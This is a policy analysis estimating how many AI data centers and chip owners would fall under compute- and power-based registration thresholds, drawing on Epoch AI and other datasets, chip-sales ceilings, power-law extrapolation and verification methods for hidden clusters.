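A data center in Vineland, New Jersey, shows why a bill's power threshold should specify IT power, facility power or average draw. Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips, owns the chips there, and Microsoft is the likely user. Epoch AI estimates that the first phase has 50 MW of IT power and, at a peak PUE of 1.4, 70 MW of facility power. Data centers usually draw 60 to 80 percent of that capacity on average, so the first phase probably averages between 42 and 56 MW.

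| What the rule measures | Vineland, MW | Above 50 MW? |
|---|---|---|
| IT power | 50 | No, exactly at the threshold |
| Facility power | 70 | Yes |
| Average draw (derived) | 42–56 | Uncertain |

H.R. 9183 uses peak load or rated capacity, so it would almost certainly cover the site. If a bill used IT power instead, a threshold of "above 50 MW" would exempt the site, but "at least 50 MW" would cover it. The site is also still growing. A July 2026 satellite image shows extra cooling units on the ground that did not yet seem connected.

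A threshold could also use the size of the grid connection, which can be larger than any of these. Core Scientific, which hosts CoreWeave's chips in Marble, North Carolina, said in 2024 that it would provide about 70 MW for computing out of 100 MW of infrastructure it owned there. When it handed over the finished site, customers were paying for about 65 MW, or about 91 MW of facility power with overhead (derived). The site could therefore count as 65, 91 or 100 MW, depending on whether the measure is the power customers pay for, total facility power or the infrastructure Core Scientific owns.

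Developers often quote the largest power figure. Applied Digital calls its first building in Ellendale, North Dakota, a 100 MW building, but Epoch AI records 68 MW of IT power. Cipher Mining gives both figures for its Barber Lake site: 168 MW of "critical IT" and 244 MW gross. The ratio of gross to IT power there is 1.45, slightly above the 1.4 that Epoch AI assumes by default, so the facility column in the table may be a little low for similar sites.

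Measuring every site by facility power instead of IT power adds six sites at the 100 MW threshold and three at 50 MW. At 500 MW it adds Google's New Albany site in Ohio, which has 453 MW of IT power and about 544 MW with overhead. At 1,000 MW it adds Abilene. The count doesn't change at 10 or 25 MW, and at 20 MW it gains only SpaceXAI's installation in Atlanta. Legislators therefore need to specify which measure they mean if they choose a high threshold, though the distinction matters little for the known AI sites at a low one.

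### Capacity that nobody is using yet

If the rule refers to actual demand, new sites are the hardest to classify. Core42's part of Lake Mariner is an extreme case. Epoch AI recorded its second building as operational on March 31, 2026, which raised the total capacity from 16 to 58 MW. But a drone video from May 8 showed that the cooling fans were not moving, which suggests that the building was not in use. Core42's capacity had passed the 20, 25 and 50 MW thresholds in one step, but its actual demand may not have passed any of them.

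Meta's site in Kuna, Idaho, is probably more typical. Epoch AI recorded the full 152 MW from June 1, but documents from the state's utility regulator suggest that the load was still rising until August. A registry based on actual demand would list such a site a few months late. This delay would matter little for an annual report on water and electricity, but much more to an authority that wants to know about a training run before it starts.

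Once sites are in full use, their average demand is close to their IT power, because cooling overhead and idle time roughly cancel out. The 99 sites have 20.4 GW of facility power. Average demand at 60 to 80 percent of that is 12.2 to 16.3 GW, compared with 15.7 GW of IT power (derived). The IT columns in the table can therefore serve as a rough, slightly high count for a rule that measures average demand.

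California's law avoids some of this confusion by requiring separate figures for maximum load and IT capacity. According to Mondaq, the annual reports also include total energy use and PUE, broken down by month unless the commission decides otherwise. This PUE is total energy divided by the energy IT equipment uses, so it is an average over time. It should be lower than the peak ratio that Epoch AI uses, because cooling takes the most power on the hottest days. Multiplying IT capacity by this PUE would therefore probably understate facility capacity.

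### One campus or three entries

The list includes three data centers that QTS runs in Sandston, Virginia, near Richmond. Epoch AI counts them separately and puts their IT power in September at 238, 180 and 144 MW. Cleanview, a company that sells data on American data centers, lists QTS Richmond as a single campus.

Together the three have 562 MW (derived). Counting them as one campus would remove two entries from every row of the table up to 100 MW and add one at 500 MW, where none of them qualifies alone. QTS would then submit one filing under a rule that applies to building operators. If the rule applied to chip owners instead, the regulator would first have to identify them, because they are undisclosed at all three sites.

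The two sources also disagree about how large campuses will become.

| Site | Epoch AI, planned IT power, MW | Cleanview, full build-out, MW | Ratio (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 | 2,401 | 1.1 |
| Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 | 2,202 | 1.1 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 | 2,844 | 1.9 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 | 6,500 | 4.0 |

Cooling and other overhead could explain the first two differences but not the others. The Hyperion figures probably differ because Cleanview includes later phases, while Epoch AI counts only construction that has started and will probably be finished. This does not affect counts of existing sites, but a law that required registration based on a project's final size would need to define how firm the plans must be.

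### Planned capacity

Under such a law, many more sites would exceed the higher thresholds. Of the 61 sites in Globaia's copy with individual figures, 33 had at least 100 MW of IT power in September, and 45 would when complete. None had 500 MW, but Amazon's site in Madison, Mississippi, and VNET's in Ulanqab, China, eventually would. At least five sites worldwide are planned to exceed 1,000 MW: the four in the table above and OpenAI's Stargate New Mexico (derived).

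Epoch AI expected four of the five unopened sites in Globaia's copy to start operating on December 30 or 31, and a second building at Google's Red Oak to start on December 1. If all of these open on time, the minimum number of sites worldwide at the 100 MW threshold will rise from 39 to 42 by the new year (derived). End-of-year dates in a forecast like this are often placeholders, so some of these openings will probably slip into 2027.

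The projected figures also contain a few apparent errors. The record for Ellendale describes 250 MW as operational at the end of 2026 but lists only 88 MW of IT power, even though the number of chips more than triples. At Madison, two new buildings add computing in March 2027 but no power. These apparent errors do not affect the current counts, but they are a reason not to rely on the projection for any single site near a threshold.

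### Data centers that are not AI sites

Free sources of this kind don't provide enough data for a table like the one above covering all data centers. Cleanview tracks AI campuses, colocation sites, company data centers and cryptocurrency mines in the United States, but it sells the exact power figures for each building. It also says that there is no government database of data centers. The SemiAnalysis model, which tracks 5,000 facilities worldwide according to Data Center Richness, is also a paid product. The comparison here omits the reports filed under the European rules and any official estimates for Britain and California. It shows the direction of the gap and some of its causes, but not how many sites meet each threshold.

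The EU's reporting rule starts at 500 kilowatts, so it applies to every EU site on the AI list. Only one of the 70 operating sites is in the EU, the 33 MW Start Campus in Sines, Portugal. Britain also has one, Google's Waltham Cross, whose 88 MW is far above both of the British bill's thresholds. California has none of the 70 operating sites and at most four of all 99 entries, because Iowa, with four, is fifth in Epoch AI's ranking of states (derived).

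So almost none of the data centers in these registries will be on any list of large AI sites. They could still contain AI chips. A building with 5 MW of them would be ten times the EU's threshold but too small for Epoch AI's list. But the registries that European and Californian law now provide would do little to help a government find frontier AI clusters, because the clusters are mostly in Texas, Ohio, Virginia and other places that have no such law.

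At the national level, only a very loose range is available. The worldwide registry at 10 MW would have at least the 69 AI sites and, if the SemiAnalysis model is close to complete, not many more than 5,000 entries. If one in ten of the facilities in the model had 10 MW or more, the registry would have about 500 entries, seven times the AI count, but that share is an illustration, not an estimate. The range also mixes sites with facilities, and a facility in the model may be one building of a larger site.

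Epoch AI's list of AI data centers omits at least one of the largest US data center campuses. Cleanview ranks Digital Dulles, in Virginia, tenth in the United States, with 1,723 MW at full build-out. Epoch AI's seven Virginia entries are instead Google's Arcola and Bristow sites, CoreWeave's Chester site, STACK's Manassas site and three QTS sites (derived). Digital Dulles may contain little AI hardware, or Epoch AI may not have studied it yet. Either way, a threshold of 10, 20 or 50 MW would cover the campus once enough of it is running.

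### AI inside larger sites

Epoch AI counts only the AI chips it estimates are at a site, not all the computing there. At Amazon's data centers in New Albany, Ohio, it treats about 44 percent of the IT power as AI, based on the types of machines Amazon rents out in the region. The AI part had 213 MW in September, so the whole site should have about 484 MW of IT power and 581 MW of facility power (derived). A 500 MW threshold would cover this site if it measured the whole facility's power, but even a 300 MW threshold would not if it counted only AI equipment.

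Lake Mariner was a more lopsided case, with AI making up at most 8 percent of its power capacity at the end of September 2025 (derived). Its developer, TeraWulf, had 245 MW of Bitcoin mining in operation and 22.5 MW of high-performance computing, the category that includes AI. The Core42 building had 16 MW of IT power, which would have been below a 20 MW threshold for AI equipment. If the threshold had applied to the whole site's power, the site would have exceeded it more than 13 times over. By July 2026, the site had about 100 MW of IT power for AI chips, and a general registry would already have listed the site.

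The best argument for leaving out the AI test is probably that several sites that now count as AI sites used to be something else. CoreWeave's site in Denton, Texas, was a Bitcoin mine. Its first 8 MW of AI computing started in May 2025, and about a year later it had 262 MW. The first CoreWeave building in Chester, Virginia, was a data center for the bank Capital One. The data center in Sines had been running for about a year and a half before it received the chips that put it on Epoch AI's list. A general registry would probably have listed all three addresses before the AI chips arrived, whereas an AI registry would have depended on somebody filing on time. A general registry would not have listed Colossus 1 in advance, though, because that site used to be an Electrolux factory.

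A general threshold produces a longer list, in which most entries have nothing to do with AI. A regulator could mitigate this by also asking each registered site which chips it has. California's law comes close to this approach but does not require sites to report their chips. The reports it requires cover floor area, cooling equipment, backup power and energy use in some detail, but these details would not reliably distinguish a large AI cluster from a large web-hosting center.

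California should still produce one of the more useful official counts. If the energy commission's published aggregates give the number of sites in each size class, they will show how many data centers exceed 10, 20, 50 and 100 MW in a state with few or no listed AI sites. From 2029 the commission must assess trends in data center load. It should already know about some of the largest sites, because it has long had authority to permit backup generators of 50 MW or more.

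## Estimating the sites that no dataset lists

The known sites give only a minimum count. Chip sales set a ceiling on how many sites could be missing, and the sizes of the known sites suggest how far below that ceiling the true number is. At the executive order's threshold of 1e20 operations per second, these methods suggest between 61 and about 110 operating sites worldwide, with a ceiling of roughly 440 (derived). At MIRI's limit of 16 H100e, they give a range of about 8,000 to 250,000, which is too wide to be useful.

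### The ceiling from chip sales

Let S be the capacity of all AI chips sold and K the capacity at the listed sites. The unlisted sites then have a combined capacity of S − K, so at most (S − K) / T of them can meet a threshold of T.

Epoch AI estimated that total installed capacity (S) was 20.2 million H100 equivalents (H100e) on March 31, 2026, and that listed sites held 5.2 million of it (K). The total counts only chips sold through 2025, to allow three months for installation. At the executive order's threshold of 50,500 H100e per site, the remaining capacity could fill at most (20,200,000 − 5,200,000) ÷ 50,500 = 297 unlisted sites (derived).

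A newer pair of figures has to be combined from two sources. Globaia's September 4 copy lists 13.9 million H100e at 86 sites, and on September 16 Epoch AI estimated that 86 sites covered 44 percent of the world's capacity. Dividing 13.9 million by 0.44 gives an S of 31.6 million, which leaves 17.7 million H100e unlisted. This S is plausible because Epoch AI reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and at that rate 20.2 million in March would have grown to about 31.4 million by mid-September (derived).

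The table divides the unlisted capacity by each threshold (derived).

| Threshold, H100e | Most unlisted sites, March 2026 | Most unlisted sites, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 15 | 17 |
| 500,000 | 30 | 35 |
| 100,000 | 150 | 177 |
| 50,500 | 297 | 350 |
| 10,000 | 1,500 | 1,770 |
| 1,000 | 15,000 | 17,700 |
| 16 | 937,500 | 1.1 million |

At most 93 of the listed sites are operating, so the worldwide upper bound at a threshold of 50,500 H100e is about 440 sites (350 + 93, derived). At 16 H100e, the upper bound is around a million sites, which is too loose to be useful to a legislator.

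The ceiling rose between March and September even though the list grew, because the stock of chips grew too. Google's chip partner Broadcom alone shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's processors in the third quarter of 2026, enough for 39 sites at the executive order's threshold (derived). Finding sites that already exist lowers the ceiling. Globaia's copy implies that the sites now on the list had 9.1 million H100e at the start of April. Using that figure for K reduces the March ceiling from 297 to about 220 (derived).

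S is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers only five chip designers, so chips from other makers could add sites that the ceiling does not allow for. It also counts delivered chips that are not yet running and does not subtract retired ones, which raises the ceiling. Most of the intervals around its sales estimates span a factor of about two. If the 90 percent interval for coverage in November, 30 to 78 percent, also applies to the September capacity, the ceiling on unlisted sites at 1e20 could be anywhere from 77 to 642 (derived).

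The sales figures are not broken down by country, so estimating a ceiling for the United States requires another assumption. In May 2025, about three quarters of the computing performance in Epoch AI's older cluster dataset was in the United States. If that share holds for the whole world today, the United States has 23.7 million H100e. Subtracting all 13.9 million at listed sites leaves enough for about 190 unlisted American sites above 1e20. The true ceiling is a little higher, because some of the listed capacity is abroad (derived).

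### Why the true number is lower

The count would reach the ceiling only if every unlisted chip were in a site of exactly 50,500 H100e. A single unlisted site with 500,000 H100e would have the capacity of about ten such sites but count as one. Small clusters at universities, banks and startups also hold some of the unlisted chips but add no sites above the threshold.

The largest sites are the most likely to be on the list already. Epoch AI thinks there are unlikely to be many sites larger than those it has found, and says big sites are easier to discover because they matter more and take up more land. The ceiling allows for 17 unlisted sites of a million H100e, but these almost certainly do not exist.

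The list is less complete at 100,000 H100e. Five operating sites now known to be above that size were missing from the table Epoch AI published in June: Google's Arcola and Waltham Cross, and Meta's Aiken, Hillsboro 2 and Los Lunas. Some may have opened since then, but the researchers probably still haven't found every site of this size, especially outside the United States.

Coverage measures capacity, not sites, so dividing the 61 known sites by the coverage of 0.45 does not give a valid estimate of the total number of sites, even though it produces a figure of 136. Suppose a country had one site with 450,000 H100e and 55 sites with 10,000 each, for a total of 1 million. A list with only the largest site would cover 45 percent of the capacity and less than 2 percent of the sites. Dividing one by 0.45 would give an estimate of about two sites instead of 56. At a threshold of 100,000 H100e,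 the same list would be complete, but the division would still give about two sites instead of one.

### Extending the curve downward

A better method uses the pattern of sizes. City populations and company revenues often roughly follow a power law, in which the number of items above a given size rises by a constant factor each time that size is halved. For data centers the formula is:

N(T) = N0 × (T0 / T)^a

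N(T) is the number of sites at or above threshold T, and N0 is the number at or above T0, a size where the list is fairly complete. The exponent a is the threshold elasticity, the percentage by which the registry shrinks when the threshold rises by one percent. If a is 1, halving the threshold doubles the registry.

A reasonable T0 is 100,000 H100e, because many American sites below that size were deliberately left off the list. N0 is then about 40, since 39 operating sites are known to have at least 100 MW of IT power. That much power corresponds to roughly 100,000 H100e at the listed sites' average of about 1,045 H100e per megawatt (13.9 million ÷ 13,300 MW, derived).

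The exponent a can be estimated from the June table. On June 11 it listed 24 operating sites with at least 100,000 H100e, excluding the duplicate test row and Alibaba's Zhangbei, which Epoch AI has since revised down. The standard estimate is the number of sites divided by the sum of ln(size ÷ T0) over those sites, which gives 24 ÷ 20.5, or about 1.2, with a standard error of about 0.24. Using only the 14 sites with at least 200,000 H100e gives 1.9 (derived). If site sizes followed a power law, the two estimates would be about the same. With so few sites, the difference could be chance, but the curve may also be steeper at the top than lower down.

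Chip sales provide a way to test this, because the small sites that a power law predicts also need chips. Unless a is exactly 1, the capacity of all sites between 16 H100e and T0 is:

N0 × T0 × a / (1 − a) × [1 − (16 / T0)^(1 − a)]

If a is 1, the sites' total capacity is N0 × T0 × ln(T0 / 16). The available capacity is about 20 million H100e, which combines the 17.7 million that is unlisted with roughly 2 million at listed sites below 100,000 H100e. The table uses a derived N0 of 40.

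| Exponent a | Sites at 50,500 H100e | Sites at 10,000 | Sites at 1,000 | Sites at 16 | Capacity needed below 100,000 H100e, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60 | 160 | 630 | 7,600 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 69 | 250 | 1,600 | 44,000 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 74 | 320 | 2,500 | 104,000 | 21 |
| 1.0 | 79 | 400 | 4,000 | 250,000 | 35 |
| 1.2 | 91 | 630 | 10,000 | 1.4 million | 114 |

The fitted exponent of 1.2 fails this test. It would need 114 million H100e, more than three times all the AI chips ever sold. Sites of 5,000 H100e or more would alone use up the 20 million available, leaving none for the many smaller clusters that exist. An exponent of about 0.9 would use roughly the available amount. The best match is about 1.0 if coverage is 30 percent and about 0.6 if it is 78 percent (derived).

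These exponents give 60 to 79 sites at the executive order's threshold, at most 18 more than the 61 already known. The estimate depends heavily on N0. If the list is missing a third of the sites above 100,000 H100e, N0 is 60. If those 20 missing sites also average 150,000 H100e, the best-fitting a falls to about 0.76 and the count at 1e20 rises to about 100, or about 110 at 30 percent coverage. The count at 10,000 H100e rises only from about 320 to about 350, because more large sites leave fewer chips for small ones (derived).

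The smooth curve could also be wrong close to the threshold, because companies construct buildings in standard sizes and a power law can't reproduce the resulting clusters of similar-sized sites. The first seven buildings at Amazon's New Carlisle site average about 43,000 H100e each. If Amazon has many single-building sites of about this size elsewhere, a threshold of 40,000 H100e would cover many more sites than the formula suggests, although a threshold of 50,500 would exclude them.

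Epoch AI's older cluster dataset offers a weak check on the estimate for smaller sites. Its 470 analyzed clusters covered an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's cluster performance in March 2025. Dividing 470 by that share gives 2,350 to 4,700 clusters (derived), the same order of magnitude as the 2,500 sites the formula gives at 1,000 H100e. Dividing by coverage is more defensible here because Epoch AI believes the cluster sizes in this dataset are broadly representative. However, some of the clusters were smaller than 1,000 H100e, and the world's stock of chips has grown a great deal since March 2025.

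At 16 H100e, the estimate varies by a factor of more than 30 across the plausible exponents, so any single figure for the number of clusters MIRI's treaty would cover is close to a guess. The only fairly safe conclusion is that the treaty would cover at least thousands of clusters.

### Chinese sites

The newer list is most likely to be missing large sites in China. The older dataset can't fill this gap because its Chinese entries are anonymous. Nobody outside Epoch AI can tell whether one of them is the same as a named site on the newer list, so adding the two together could count some sites twice.

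The best-documented Chinese site is Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts it at 81,000 H100e, or 1.6e20 operations per second, with 170 MW of IT power. The first building opened in June 2025 with 19,000 H100e. By May 2026 the site had 41,000, still below the executive order's threshold, which it passed in August when a third building opened. To judge whether buildings were running, Epoch AI's researchers used water vapor above the cooling towers, parked cars and the colored streaks that spinning fans leave in satellite images.

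When Epoch AI published its study of Horinger on November 6, the site had 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. By the end of the month, Colossus 2 had grown to 1,475,000 H100e, which lowers the figure to 5.5 percent (derived).

Although Horinger has little computing capacity, its power capacity is not small. Its Huawei Ascend chips provide about 476 H100e per megawatt of IT power. At that ratio, a Chinese site needs 106 MW to reach 1e20 operations per second, compared with 43 MW at Colossus 2 (derived). Sites built with Huawei chips should therefore be easier to find than American sites with the same computing capacity, and a power threshold would cover more of them.

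The next large site may be a data center that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek is building in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips there, according to TechNode (2026), which cites people familiar with the matter. Epoch AI's projection for a future Horinger building implies about 0.49 H100e per Ascend 950DT, so DeepSeek's installation would have about 78,000 H100e, nearly the same as Horinger today (derived). DeepSeek intends to use the chips to run its models, not train them, but a capacity-based threshold would apply either way. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make.

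China also has many AI data centers that are probably much smaller. A research institute affiliated with the Chinese government counted more than 250 built or announced by mid-2024, according to Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025). Strider, an American intelligence firm, identified more than 750 EFLOPS of projected capacity, or 7.5e20 operations per second. If the two figures cover roughly the same data centers and the operations are 8-bit, the average is about 1,500 H100e per data center. The total capacity would be enough for only seven sites at 1e20, or perhaps 15 if the figure refers to 16-bit operations (derived).

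Those plans are old, and a more recent limit allows many more sites. China had about 15 percent of the performance in Epoch AI's older dataset in May 2025. The same share of today's world total would be 4.7 million H100e, enough for 93 sites at the executive order's threshold (derived). At least two Chinese sites, Horinger and Wuhu, are above 1e20, and the total could plausibly be ten or twenty without contradicting any public figures.

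Smuggling makes some chips harder to locate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI finds the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 H100s, enough for one site at nearly twice the executive order's threshold or for 6,000 clusters of 16 (derived). The worldwide ceiling already includes these chips because their makers sold them, but a count by country would probably assign them to the wrong country.

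### How small a site can be and still be found

A registry depends first on owners reporting their own sites. Without their help, an authority's chance of finding a missing site depends mainly on the site's size. In notes to its draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, MIRI judges that sites above 100,000 H100e are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate sites down to about 10,000. It considers the prospects unclear at 1,000 and expects the search to become quite difficult below 100.

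The table also shows the IT power of a site at each size (derived). The first estimates use the ratios at today's five largest sites. The second assume Nvidia's Rubin chips and use the ratio in Nvidia's 100 MW design.

| Site size, H100e | MIRI's judgment | IT power today, MW | IT power with Rubins, MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy to find | 81–127 | 28 |
| 10,000 | Probably relatively easy | 8–13 | 2.8 |
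| 1,000 | Unclear | 0.8–1.3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | Quite difficult below this size | 0.08–0.13 | 0.03 |

MIRI bases its judgment about the largest sites on their physical footprint, their power draw and the fact that many are already publicly known. Epoch AI's work supports this, since a small team has found dozens of these sites using commercial satellite images and public records. The notes cite no test or study for the 10,000 figure. The smallest operating site in the count, SpaceXAI's in Atlanta, has 11,470 H100e, so open sources can sometimes reveal a site of that size. But the chip numbers for Atlanta came from documents submitted to a county authority, and a secret site would not leave such records.

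Power draw is also a weaker clue at 10,000 H100e, because a site of 8 to 13 MW resembles thousands of ordinary data centers. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others. The paper adds that even telling a data center from another industrial building may be hard, and that cooling equipment is the feature most likely to give it away. Constantly running chips may keep a building within a narrow temperature range all day, so infrared images can help show that it is in use, but not what the chips are computing.

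Finding smaller sites would take other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using records from companies that supply data center components, and combining aerial images with inspections of suspect sites. It also notes that whistleblower programs and tracking of chip ownership could work even if a developer splits its computing among fairly small clusters. MIRI's notes add sales records, interviews with technicians who build data centers, and police investigations. These methods depend on a government's cooperation within its own borders, so they are least reliable if the government is hiding the site. Scher and colleagues think that large secret state-run AI facilities probably do not exist today, but this could change as governments come to see AI as strategically important.

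MIRI's notes suggest that a treaty could begin with the sites easiest to find. Owners of more than 100,000 H100e would have to declare and centralize their chips in the first ten days, and owners of more than 10,000 in the next 30. However, this would give a state more time to hide the rest.

The smallest cluster that an authority must monitor may also shrink faster than detection improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, and conclude that this cluster size falls at the same rate. A threshold of 10,000 H100e would have to drop to about 1,100 after two years to give the same protection (derived). That is close to the size at which MIRI is no longer sure a site could be found.

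## How many owners would have to register

The 61 known sites above 1e20 operations per second belong to far fewer companies. At least ten companies own the chips there, and nine of them have chips at American sites. Five companies own at least 40 of the 61 sites (derived). The number of registrants also depends on whether the law holds chip owners, building operators or tenants responsible.

### The official estimate

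The Commerce Department seems to have made the only official estimate of how many companies a compute threshold would cover. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), the proposed rule that would have replaced the executive order's temporary definition, puts the number at "between zero and 15 companies". When CCIA objected to the burden, it used the top of this range, dividing the bureau's 5,000 hours a year among 15 companies to get 333 hours each. That is the lowest average the bureau's figures allow. With ten companies, the average would be 500 hours (derived).

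The bureau didn't name the companies or explain how it had counted them. It cited Epoch AI's April 2024 work on large AI models and wrote that all or virtually all models in use fell below the threshold for models. It had also sent AI developers a mandatory survey in January 2024, but the notice contains no results from it. A rough upper limit was enough because the estimate comes from the part of the notice where an agency must show that a rule won't hurt small businesses, which here meant companies with revenue of up to $47 million.

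The range covers developers that train a model with more than 1e26 total operations and companies "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster above 1e20 operations per second. In September 2024, the second group could still have been empty. Epoch AI's current figures put Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, at 100,556 H100e in August 2024, about twice the threshold. But the chips were in three buildings, each below the threshold, so Google would have had to report the site only if the links between the buildings were faster than 300 Gbit/s.

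Two years later, nine companies are known to own chips at American sites above the threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, but would probably have to report because of their training runs. Today's equivalent of the bureau's figure is therefore at least 11, which is still within the original range.

### The dispute over the burden

Spread over four quarterly reports, 333 hours is about 83 hours per report, or two weeks of one person's work (derived). CCIA wanted to report once or twice a year and to have 60 days instead of 30 to answer the bureau's questions. It also complained that the draft was unclear about clusters a company had already reported and was still running.

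If every running cluster needed a full report each quarter, the work would grow with the number of sites, and Google would have much more to do than a company with one building. In its introduction to the rule, the bureau promised that companies with no changes could send a simple notification, but the regulation's text describes a short confirmation only for companies with no covered activities to report. Those companies would have had to keep confirming this for seven quarters, so the list of companies filing would have shrunk slowly even if some sold their clusters.

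In *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, asked for more extensive quarterly reports and a confidential channel for workers at the companies. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar warned on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects. That objection is weak for clusters, because enough chips to reach the threshold would cost about $1.6 billion (derived from the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give for 16 H100s).

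### Who owns the known sites

The table groups the 61 sites above 1e20 operations per second by chip owner (derived). It uses Epoch AI's November 30, 2026, copy for the five largest sites and Globaia's September 4 copy for most of the others.

| Chip owner | Sites in the United States | Sites worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 15 | 16 |
| Meta | 12 | 12 |
| Amazon | 5 | 5 |
| Microsoft | 5 | 5 |
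| CoreWeave | 3 | 4 |
| SpaceXAI | 2 | 2 |
| Oracle | 1 | 2 |
| Core42 | 1 | 1 |
| Nebius | 1 | 1 |
| Huawei | 0 | 2 |
| Not assigned | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 54 | 61 |

Epoch AI's records list the owner for 33 of the 50 assigned sites. For the other 17, the owner is inferred from the site's name, such as Google Lincoln. Names can be misleading, since Nebius owns the chips at "Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey", so names that seem to refer to a tenant or a building operator are not used. This leaves Anthropic Lake Mariner, STACK NVA02 and DayOne Nusajaya unassigned. The owners at the three QTS sites near Richmond are undisclosed, and five more sites from Globaia's copy have no owner assigned here.

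The next table gives a range for the number of owners at each threshold, with the power thresholds measured in IT power (derived). The low end is the count if every unassigned site belongs to a company already counted, and the high end is the count if each belongs to a different new company. The low end is probably closer to the true number, because three of the unassigned sites are on one campus and the biggest companies own most of the sites whose owners are known.

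| Threshold | US sites | US owners | Sites worldwide | Owners worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e20 operations per second | 54 | 9–18 | 61 | 10–21 |
| 20 MW | 58 | 9–20 | 68 | 12–26 |
| 50 MW | 55 | 9–19 | 61 | 11–23 |
| 100 MW | 36 | 7–15 | 39 | 9–18 |

The proposed rule excluded sparsity but did not name a number format. If the bureau had meant 16-bit speed, the threshold would have been about 101,000 H100e. Core42 and Nebius are below that, which leaves eight known owners, seven of them with American sites (derived). The eighth is Huawei, whose Horinger site had 117,231 H100e in Globaia's September copy. Huawei would also fall below the threshold if Epoch AI's later estimate of 81,000 is right.

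The rule applied to companies organized under American law, including their foreign branches. The registry could therefore have included Google's site in Britain, CoreWeave's in Norway and Oracle's in Indonesia without any increase in the number of owners. A foreign company that owned chips in the United States directly, rather than through an American subsidiary, might not have had to file.

These ranges cover only owners of known AI sites. A general power threshold would also cover owners of ordinary data centers, and there is no comparable source for counting them.

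### How concentrated ownership is

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 40 to 51 of the 61 sites, or 66 to 84 percent, depending on who owns the unassigned ones (derived). This is consistent with Epoch AI's separate estimate that these five companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Google had the most capacity of any company because of the chips it designs itself.

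The 71 percent also limits how many other owners there could be. If the share stayed the same until September 2026, everyone else had about 9.2 million of the world's roughly 31.6 million H100e. SpaceXAI had about 1.4 million of that. The remaining 7.8 million would be enough for at most 153 more companies with 50,500 H100e each, so the maximum is about 160 owners worldwide, compared with about 440 sites (derived). Because the world total is very uncertain, this maximum could be from 80 to about 240. The true number is probably much lower, since much of this capacity belongs to companies far above or far below the threshold.

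Most small owners probably buy from Nvidia. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has repeatedly disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data center revenue. An authority looking for the smaller owners could start with Nvidia's other customers, but Nvidia often sells to companies that assemble servers, so it may not know who ends up with the chips.

"Owner" is also less precise than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to owners without strict legal or financial criteria. Some of the chips it credits to a technology company may partly belong to a data center developer or outside investors, often through a company set up for a single project. This is true of some of SpaceXAI's data centers, and Epoch AI expects it to be true of Meta's Hyperion. A registry based on legal title might therefore list several unfamiliar project companies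 in place of one familiar name, which would make it longer and harder to use. A rule based on control would avoid this.

### Owner, operator or tenant

At the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Crusoe developed the site and probably runs the buildings, although Epoch AI's data do not record building operators. A law that held chip owners responsible would cover Oracle. California's AB 1577 holds responsible whoever oversees daily operations of the entire facility, so a Texas version would probably cover Crusoe but not Oracle or OpenAI. The Commerce Department's wording is less clear, because Oracle acquired the chips but a company that keeps them in its building arguably also possesses them.

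The site in New Carlisle, Indiana, is simpler because Amazon owns the chips. Amazon probably runs the buildings as well, since they follow its standard design. It would be responsible for registering under either rule, while Anthropic, which uses the site, would have to register only if the law also covered tenants.

| Site | Chip owner | Probable building operator | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | Crusoe | OpenAI |
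| New Carlisle | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Vineland, New Jersey | Nebius | DataOne | Microsoft (likely) |
| Marble, North Carolina | CoreWeave | Core Scientific | OpenAI (speculative) |

If the duty fell on building operators, the registry would have at least 12 companies for the 54 American sites and at least 15 for the 61 sites worldwide (derived). This assumes that Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceXAI and Huawei run the buildings they don't rent, and that developers and landlords run the rest. The list would lose Oracle, CoreWeave, Core42 and Nebius and gain nine companies that mostly house other people's chips: Crusoe, Core Scientific, TeraWulf, QTS, STACK, DataOne and Chirisa in the United States, and DayOne and Bulk Infrastructure abroad. The upper limits would be 17 and 21, because only six sites have no assigned operator.

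Operators are easier to identify than chip owners. QTS, for example, is publicly known to run three sites whose chip owners are undisclosed. But a list of operators would not show who controls the computing, so a law could require operators to name the chip owners in their buildings. If owners and operators each had to register instead, there would be at least 16 entries in the United States and 19 worldwide, with companies in both roles registering only once (derived).

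The tenant list would be the most useful for tracking who could train a dangerous system, and the hardest to compile. OpenAI would have one entry, but it might use six sites above the threshold, all owned by Oracle, Microsoft or CoreWeave. Epoch AI is sure only that OpenAI uses the Abilene site. It rates OpenAI's use of Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, as likely and its use of the other four as speculative.

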